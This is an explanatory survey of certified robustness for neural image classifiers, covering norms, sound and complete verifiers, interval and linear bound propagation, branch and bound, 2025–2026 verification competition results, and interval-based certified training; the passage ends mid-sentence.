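# Certified robustness in adversarial machine learning: interval bounds, Lipschitz networks, randomized smoothing and the trade-off between radius and accuracy

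## What a robustness certificate guarantees

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The picture is a vector x of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the one with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. Certified robustness is the study of classifiers whose predictions come with a guarantee that changing the given picture by less than a stated amount cannot alter the predicted label.

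The field grew out of the discovery that very small changes to an input can make a trained network mislabel it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by solving a minimisation problem to find the right disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name "adversarial example" for an input x' that lies very close to x but receives a different label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the usual illustration, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see.

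### Measuring the size of a change

Whether x' is "very close" to x depends on how we measure the pixel-by-pixel change, δ = x' − x. Work on certificates mostly uses three norms, and each permits a different kind of tampering.

- The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels. A budget of 1 pays for turning one pixel from black to white, or for moving 255 pixels by one grey level each (ordinary image files store brightness in 255 steps).
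- The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length: square every change, add them up, take the square root. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale. An l_2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 80 levels to ten pixels, 25 to a hundred, or 8 to a thousand.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel in the image move at once by up to 8 levels, and no pixel by more.

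In an image of only two pixels, the allowed set around x would be a diamond for l_1, a disc for l_2 and a square for l_infinity. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, estimated the smallest changes that fool an image network called VGG-19. As the geometry suggests, these changes are concentrated on a few pixels when the subscript p is close to 1 and spread over the whole image when p is large. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the norm is stated, and radii convert poorly from one norm to another. A small ball also leaves out some changes an attacker might try. A second example in Anderson and colleagues' survey is a stop sign with stickers on it, a visible change that falls well outside such a ball.

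### Robustness at a point, and who gets to claim it

A classifier is ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. A *certificate* is a guarantee that this holds, and the *certified radius* at x is the distance, in a specified norm, up to which the guarantee holds. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true distance from x to the decision boundary, where the label changes, and is sometimes much smaller.

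*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, frames the task as an optimisation problem. For each rival class, the aim is to find the minimum of the true class's score minus the rival's over all inputs in the ball of radius ε around x. If every minimum is positive, no input in the ball can change the label. A positive lower bound on each minimum proves the same thing, so the exact values aren't needed, and much of the field consists of ways to compute such bounds efficiently.

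A program that answers the question for a given classifier, x and ε is a *verifier*. It is *sound* if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball. It is *complete* if it settles every query given enough time, with a proof or with the adversarial example itself. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown" for an input that is in fact robust, because its lower bound came out negative while the true minimum was positive. A complete verifier also yields a radius: run it at some ε, then halve the remaining interval until the answer is precise enough. (The phrase "false positive" is treacherous here. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts a missed violation as a false negative; Li and colleagues, for whom a correct certificate is the positive outcome, call the same mistake a false positive.)

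Researchers report these properties as percentages of a test set. *Clean accuracy* is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* at radius r is the percentage that it labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. An r fixed in advance is called the *perturbation budget*. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the percentage that the classifier labels correctly and for which a given set of attacks, run within the budget, finds no adversarial example.

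True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the empirical accuracy measured under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack flips 300 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 450. At most 600 images are robust and at least 450 are, so true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. For the 150 images in between, either the attack was too weak or the verifier too loose. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a tighter verifier can only raise the lower one. Low certified accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence of a fragile network. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, since a network may be hard to fool with no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may be robust only within tiny radii.

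### The linear classifier, where the answer is exact

A linear two-class classifier computes a single score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the score. To reach the boundary, a change δ must cancel the score, so |w·δ| has to equal |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

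The q-norm is the *dual* of the p-norm. The dual of l_2 is l_2, while l_1 and l_infinity are each other's duals. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some δ always attains equality, so the right-hand side is the exact distance to the boundary. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) sets out this result.

A linear classifier with weights w = (4, −2, 2, 1) and bias b = −1.8 gives the four-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.8 = 0.9.

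| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Exact radius | Cheapest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | largest weight: 4 | 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 | lower the first pixel by 0.225 and leave the rest |
| l_2 | √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 | move all four pixels in proportion to their weights |
| l_infinity | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 | 0.9 / 9 = 0.1 | move every pixel by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score |

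The formula ignores the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Enforcing that rule cannot bring the nearest allowed point on the boundary any closer, so the certificate remains valid. With more than two classes, the calculation is repeated for each rival class, using the difference between its weights and those of the predicted class, and the smallest result is the certified radius.

The l_infinity radius can be very small for larger images. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, like a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, every weight is +1 or −1, and the score is 7.84. The l_1 radius is then 7.84 and the l_2 radius is 0.28, but the l_infinity radius is only 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. Changing one pixel by that amount barely affects the score, but changing all 784 in the directions that lower it reduces the score to zero. Random noise rarely has this pattern. Franceschi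 and colleagues prove that in the l_2 norm a linear classifier tolerates random noise of the order of √d times its adversarial distance, where d is the number of pixels. In this example, that is a factor of about 28. Testing a classifier on noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst case.

The distance formula for linear classifiers partly carries over to neural networks. A ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of these units divides its input space into polytopes and acts as a linear classifier on each one. Croce and colleagues apply the formula inside the polytope that contains x. If the decision boundary is nearer than the edge of the polytope, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. If not, the distance to the edge is still a valid certificate. In normally trained networks the polytopes are too small for this to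 give a useful radius, so Croce and colleagues change the training to enlarge them.

### Why surviving attacks was not enough

The older way to assess a defence is to attack it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts at a random point in the ball, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer), returns to the ball if it has left, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017)1formulates it as the min-max problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the loss at the worst point in the ball around each training image. The paper's best models kept 89% accuracy against PGD on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

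PGD may not find the point with the highest loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses fell in a narrow band. This is good evidence but not proof, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still called adversarial training the canonical defence, and listed it among those that make a network more robust without certifying anything.

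*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven seemed strong only because an attacker could not use their gradients. The causes were a non-differentiable step, randomness at test time, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, and by approximating or averaging the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the defences' own designers had chosen. They explain this record by pointing out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. Cohen and colleagues describe certified defences as an attempt to escape this "cat-and-mouse game".

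### Why exact checking is hard

A complete verifier would settle whether a given network is robust, and such verifiers exist for small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU units. Each unit is either active or inactive. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the query becomes an easy linear program. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, and in the worst case a solver has to check them all. Reluplex avoided most of this case splitting on its test case, 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

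Katz and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete, like the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly. To show that the problem is NP-hard, they turn a formula into a network, with small groups of units that act as "not", "or" and "and", so that the output reaches a set value only if some input satisfies the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had guessed an input and checked it, without showing that such an input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange guess the state of each unit instead. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

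Approximating the radius is also computationally hard. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would find. In 2026, Brau and colleagues describe verification research as focused on incomplete methods, and rule out complete verification for real-time use on networks of interesting size. However, NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a designer can still train a network that is easy to check, and most certified classifiers are made this way.

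### What a certificate leaves open

Each certificate applies to one input. A certified accuracy of 60% is measured over a test set, so a new photograph still needs its own computation, which may give a radius close to zero.

The certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every input. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, so this classifier scores 10% at any radius on a test set with ten equally common classes.

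Some certificates hold only with a stated probability. A deterministic verifier never certifies a non-robust input, but a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability α, such as 0.1%. At that setting, 10,000 non-robust inputs could yield ten false certificates on average. Randomized smoothing is probabilistic because it predicts the class that wins a vote over noisy copies of the input, and Cohen and colleagues can only estimate the vote shares by sampling.

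Three families of methods produce most of the certificates in use, and they ask for quite different things from the network.

| Family | What it assumes | What it proves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds propagated through the network | Access to all weights, and usable bounds for every type of layer; in practice, training aimed at certification | A deterministic radius, chiefly in l_infinity | Little more than a forward pass for simple intervals, far more for tighter relaxations, exponential time in the worst case for exact answers |
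| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | Layers that each have a known limit on how much they magnify a change | A deterministic radius proportional to the margin, usually in l_2 | One forward pass per input, but constrained layers throughout training |
| Randomized smoothing | Only a base classifier that copes with noisy inputs | A radius for the smoothed classifier, in l_2 for Gaussian noise, with a stated probability | Many forward passes per input, and more of them for higher confidence |

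## Bounding a network's outputs with intervals and linear relaxations

Most verifiers for trained networks start with a lower bound that takes little compute on the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's, and certify the input if every bound is positive. If any bound is negative, the verifier needs a tighter bound or an adversarial example.

### Interval bound propagation

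The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. With an l_infinity budget of ε, each input x_i can lie anywhere between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) turns these ranges into a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the scores. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules for the two operations that make up most image classifiers.

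- An *affine layer* computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. If the inputs have centres μ and half-widths r, the outputs have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Moving input j by r_j shifts output i by at most |W_ij|r_j, and in the worst case all these shifts add up.
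- A *ReLU* turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both ends works for any increasing function, such as the sigmoid.

The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

This example network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, with no limits on brightness for simplicity, and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The score difference is z = h1 − h2, and the prediction holds as long as z is positive. The input is (1.0, 0.4) and the budget is 0.25.

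| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| z = h1 − h2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.8 |

Both hidden ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lower bound on z is −0.2, so IBP fails to certify the input. Yet z equals (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 everywhere in the ball, and x2 is at least 0.15. The true minimum of z is 0.3, so the prediction is safe.

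The bound of −0.2 combines two values that cannot occur together. The first unit falls to 0.9 only when x1 is 0.75, and the second rises to 1.1 only when x1 is 1.25. IBP allows this combination because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track the inputs they share.

This error grows with depth. For example, eight affine layers that each rotate a point in the plane by 45 degrees make a full turn, so the output equals the input. But each layer multiplies the intervals' half-widths by √2, so after eight layers the intervals are 16 times too wide. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that IBP bounds can be quite weak for general networks, and they address this by training a network on the bounds themselves.

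Part of the loss is easy to avoid. Suppose the two scores in the example were 2·h1 and h1 + h2, so that their difference is still h1 − h2. Bounding them separately gives at least 1.8 for the first and at most 3.0 for the second, so the bound on their difference is at least −1.2. Gowal and colleagues instead merge the final affine layer with the subtraction and bound h1 − h2 directly, which brings the lower bound back to −0.2.

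### Linear relaxations

Tightening the bound from −0.2 to 0.3 requires carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example, the x1 terms cancel, leaving z = 2·x2, and substituting the range of x2 only at the end gives the exact minimum. This approach is called *linear bound propagation*. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it adds no error when it composes linear functions. It would also handle the eight rotations exactly.

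ReLUs make a network's outputs hard to bound. A unit is *stable* if its input, the *pre-activation*, has the same sign throughout the ball. The unit then either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero. If the pre-activation's range [l, u] includes both signs, the unit is *unstable* and no single linear formula describes it, so a linear relaxation bounds the ReLU with one straight line above it and one below.

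```
                                  * (u, u)
                          .   /
                  .       /
          .           /
  *===============*
(l, 0)          (0, 0)
```

The bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u) is the ReLU itself. The dotted line joins its two ends, and the triangle between them is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU on this range. For a pre-activation a and an output h, the upper line is

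h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

and any line h ≥ αa with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works backwards from the scores with these lines:

1. Write the score difference as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is never larger than the true difference.
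3. Replace each pre-activation with the affine formula that computes it from the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain. The lower bound now has the form w·x + c, and its minimum over the ball is w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁, where x₀ is the original input.

The last step is the calculation for a linear classifier, with the l_1 norm as the dual of l_infinity.

Raising the budget in the example to 0.35 makes the second unit unstable, with a pre-activation between −0.1 and 1.3. Its output has a negative weight in z, so the lower bound on z uses the upper line, h2 ≤ (1.3/1.4)(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Substituting gives z ≥ 0.071·x1 + 1.929·x2 − 0.093, which is smallest at the corner (0.65, 0.05), where it equals 0.05. This is below the true minimum of 0.1 but still positive, so the certificate holds.

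| Budget | Interval bound on z | Linear bound on z | True minimum of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.38 | −0.72 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

At this input, intervals certify a radius of 0.2 and linear relaxations about 0.367, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.4.

Step 2 needs a range [l, u] for every hidden unit. The tightest simple option is to run the same backward procedure on each hidden unit as if it were the output. In their tutorial on the method, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the compute needed for one backward pass to that needed for a gradient. A pass is therefore fast enough to repeat many times, though on a deep network this option needs many more passes than IBP does.

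Several seemingly different methods follow this scheme and differ mainly in how they choose the lower line. CROWN and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, use a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller region between the two lines. Wong and Kolter started from a linear program that minimises the score difference subject to the triangle of every unit. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem whose feasible solutions each give a valid bound on the first. This let them fix one dual solution in advance and compute the bound from it without solving the program. Their choice of solution amounts to a lower line parallel to the upper one. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the certificate is sound whenever the search stops.

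### The limit of treating units one at a time

Even with the best slopes, the lower bound can fall below the true minimum. For the same two hidden units around the input (0, 0) with a budget of 1, suppose the score difference is z = 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, hence z ≥ −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, because h1 + h2 is never more than 2. The sum is 2·x1 when both units are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is.

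The triangle is already the smallest convex region for one unit considered alone, so no other choice of lines would help. The missing constraint, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, involves both units. Salman and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that CROWN, the Wong–Kolter dual and related methods all approximate the same kind of linear program and cannot give a tighter bound than its exact solution. Using a great deal of computation, they solved that program exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that most of the gap between certified robustness and robustness measured by attacks remained.

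*Multi-neuron relaxations* get past the barrier by adding constraints that link several units, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2. One way to find such a constraint is to fix its left-hand side, bound it separately for each combination of active and inactive units (four combinations for two units), and keep the weakest bound. However, the number of possible constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, count 4 basic constraint patterns for a group of two units, 20 for three and 72 for four.

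Shmuel and Katz compromise by adding joint constraints for only two or three units, chosen where the separate relaxations seem loosest. In a six-unit example network, DeepPoly gives the output a lower bound of −0.15, which is too loose to prove it non-negative, while a few joint constraints raise the bound to 0.1. They also tested the idea in Marabou, a complete verifier, on 344 robustness queries about small fully connected networks for MNIST. With a limit of just under four hours per query, Marabou solved 202 queries when it started from DeepPoly bounds and 301 when it also used the selected joint constraints. Adding joint constraints for nearly all units cut the total to 94, because computing them used up the time. Shmuel and Katz used their own implementation of this full approach, so specialised tools may do better. Still, the results show that a tighter relaxation helps only if computing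 it leaves the verifier enough time to solve the query.

### Branch and bound

Another way past the barrier is to stop relaxing a unit and consider its two states separately. At a budget of 0.38, the linear bound for the first example is −0.04 although the true minimum is 0.04. The second unit is unstable, with a pre-activation between −0.16 and 1.36. *Branch and bound* proceeds as follows:

1. Split the query in two. In one case x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and the unit is active; in the other x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and it is inactive.
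2. Bound the active case. The unit passes its input on, so z = 2·x2, which is at least 0.04.
3. Bound the inactive case. The unit outputs zero, so z = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.62 + 0.02 = 0.64.
4. Close every case with a positive bound. Here both cases close and the input is certified. Otherwise, pick another unstable unit in each open case and go back to the first step.

The procedure is complete for ReLU networks because, as in Reluplex, once every unit's state is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so the method depends on closing them early. If a case closes after three splits, the method doesn't need to check any combination of the remaining units' states within it, and tighter bounds close cases sooner.

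The third step above did not use the fact that x1 is at most x2 in the inactive case. Enforcing this condition would have raised the bound from 0.64 to 1.24. The difference does not matter here, but in a large network it can determine whether a case is verified. β-CROWN includes such conditions in the backward pass by attaching an adjustable multiplier, β, to each split.

The order of the splits matters too. Shmuel and Katz describe a common rule that estimates the output bound each possible split would produce and picks the most promising. A verifier can instead split the input region rather than the ReLUs. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial, cut the box of allowed inputs along its longest side, or along the side to which the current bound is most sensitive, and process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. This suits controllers with a handful of inputs,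 but images have thousands, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, combines these parts. A typical run starts with a PGD attack, since one adversarial example settles the query at once. If the attack fails, the verifier makes a single bounding pass, and only if that is inconclusive does it start branch and bound. For harder queries it adds *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that can link several units as the multi-neuron relaxations do.

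A failed attack cannot replace the later stages, because it can miss adversarial inputs. Gowal and colleagues give the example of an image of an "eight" that they attacked with 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, at a budget of 0.1. Every attempt failed, but an exhaustive search then found an input within the same budget that the network labelled "two".

### Network sizes and running times in 2026

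The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition is the best guide to what is practical. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports growth to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

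α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track on a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it over two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and it combines much the same techniques: bound propagation, adjustable slopes and branch and bound.

Not every query in these totals concerns image robustness, and the difficulty varies a great deal. Three benchmarks show the range.

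| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 45 networks with 300 ReLU units and 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Two residual networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

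Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu in 2017. Some of the original queries took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, each within about two minutes. Many of the proofs still need branching. A deliberately simple entry that used only an attack and α-CROWN bounds, without branching, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

The 80% rate on CIFAR-100 covers only the harder queries, because the benchmark's designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. But they had also used CROWN bounds in training these networks, which makes them much easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

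Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16 for ImageNet, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel change, which leaves far fewer units unstable than changing all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers, by contrast, were cut to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, with a perturbation radius of 1/255, because the attention mechanism is so hard to bound.

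The third benchmark is the most telling for robustness certificates, because its networks come from recent certified training and should be about as easy to verify as accurate networks get. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. As Ladner and colleagues report, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries ran out of time. The share was only 1.3% for the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a budget of 8/255, but 14.3% for a wide network trained for 2/255. That network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and if every undecided image were robust, the figure would be 74.6%. (The 60 competition queries over-represent slow and unsolved cases by design, which explains the low success rate in the table.)

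These running times also restrict research on the networks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) wanted to compare many training configurations by certified accuracy but judged complete verification of every candidate infeasible. They searched with faster, incomplete bounds and used the complete verifier only for the final assessment.

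## Training networks that interval bounds can certify

*Certified training* puts a verifier's bound into the training loss, which makes a network much easier to verify but considerably reduces its clean accuracy. Interval bounds certify almost nothing on a normally trained network, but they work well on one trained to keep them narrow. Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way for perturbations of up to 8/255. Interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and an exact solver with up to ten minutes per image raised the figure only to 32.0%.

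### Why interval bounds start out so loose

In the two-unit example above, the input x1 reaches the score difference z = h1 − h2 along two paths, with weight +1 through h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and −1 through h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The two effects cancel, but IBP adds their sizes, which loosens the bound. Both paths from x2 have weight +1, so adding their sizes doesn't loosen the bound.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this loss by *tightness*, which is the width of the smallest interval containing the true outputs divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. At a budget of 0.25, z ranges from 0.3 to 1.3, while IBP gives −0.2 to 1.8, so the tightness is 0.5. A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact.

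For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP half-widths are |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel. In a freshly initialised network the signs are random, so a sum of n terms grows roughly like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Tightness, the exact width divided by the IBP width, therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. For 500 hidden units, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of 0.056, which makes the bounds about 18 times too wide. The error compounds with depth, and their formula gives a tightness below 0.0002 for seven random linear layers of width 500, which makes the bounds more than 5,000 times too wide.

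Adversarial training hardly helps. A small CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained against PGD attacks at 2/255 ended with a tightness of 0.001.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true class's score minus the rival's, so it is small when the true class wins clearly. Gowal and colleagues compute this loss twice for each training image. The first copy uses the ordinary scores z. The second uses a set of worst-case scores ẑ(ε), in which the true class gets its lower interval bound and every rival gets its upper bound. The training loss is the weighted sum

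L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, y is the true label and κ lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case term is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

We can see what this does to the weights by giving the second hidden unit an adjustable output weight b, so that z = h1 − b·h2. The clean score difference is 1.4 − 0.6b, and the interval lower bound is 0.9 − 1.1b. Reducing b raises the bound almost twice as fast as it raises the clean score difference.

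| Output weight b | Clean score difference | Interval lower bound | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

Halving the original weight is enough to certify the input. At b = 0 the bound is exact, but the network no longer uses its second unit.

Training on the full budget from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where both terms of the loss are the same, and slowly raise it to the target while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. The schedule for ε proved necessary in their ablation tests. They also found that a training budget larger than the test budget can help. Their best MNIST network at a test budget of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

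On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, this recipe raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 80.7% to 92.0%. It was also fast. One pass over the MNIST training set took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network with 8 million parameters on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at 1/255 was only 6.1%, and its clean accuracy was 16%, compared with 51% after ordinary training. By 2026 the best certified accuracy on that benchmark had risen to 14%.

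### What narrow intervals cost

Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network has exact interval bounds at every input only if, for each input and output, all the paths with nonzero weight between them have the same sign. This condition leaves the network much less freedom to fit its data. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, for example, only 19 of the 100 overall input-to-output signs are free, and those 19 determine the rest.

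IBP training pushes networks close to this extreme, as a comparison on one four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture shows. IBP-R adds a mild penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training, and SABR compromises by computing intervals on a smaller region. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
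|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 0.001 | 81.2% / not reported | 0.007 | 69.3% / not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls at both budgets as the intervals get tighter. At 2/255, the network with the best certified accuracy has intervals that are still 30 times too wide, because a stronger verifier can make up for loose intervals. At 8/255, the networks with nearly exact intervals have the best certified accuracy.

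Tightness also explains why certified training works better with wide networks than with deep ones. At random initialisation, interval bounds lose tightness exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so deeper networks need more restrictive training to recover it. When Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network kept helping, though by less each time. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified test accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. The gain is small, but Mao and colleagues point out that several years of new training methods had brought improvements of similar size.

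### Successors to IBP training

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, tightens the bound used in the training loss. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the final scores with a single backward pass using linear relaxations, then shifts gradually towards pure intervals as ε rises. A later technique, loss fusion, reduces computation by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each score difference separately.

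Shi and colleagues (2021) worked on the start of training. They draw the initial weights from a narrower distribution so that the intervals don't grow rapidly from layer to layer, add a penalty that limits the growth of the bounds, and put batch normalisation before every ReLU to balance the numbers of active and inactive units. These changes allowed a much shorter training schedule, and most later methods adopted them. The narrower distribution makes the intervals smaller but not tighter relative to the true range, because scaling all the weights of a layer changes the true range and the IBP range by the same factor.

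The next methods gave up the guaranteed bound during training. SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) runs a PGD attack to find a damaging point, places a small box near it inside the permitted ball, and propagates intervals from that box only. The box's size relative to the ball is an adjustable fraction. At 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and at 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, computes both losses and adds them with weights:

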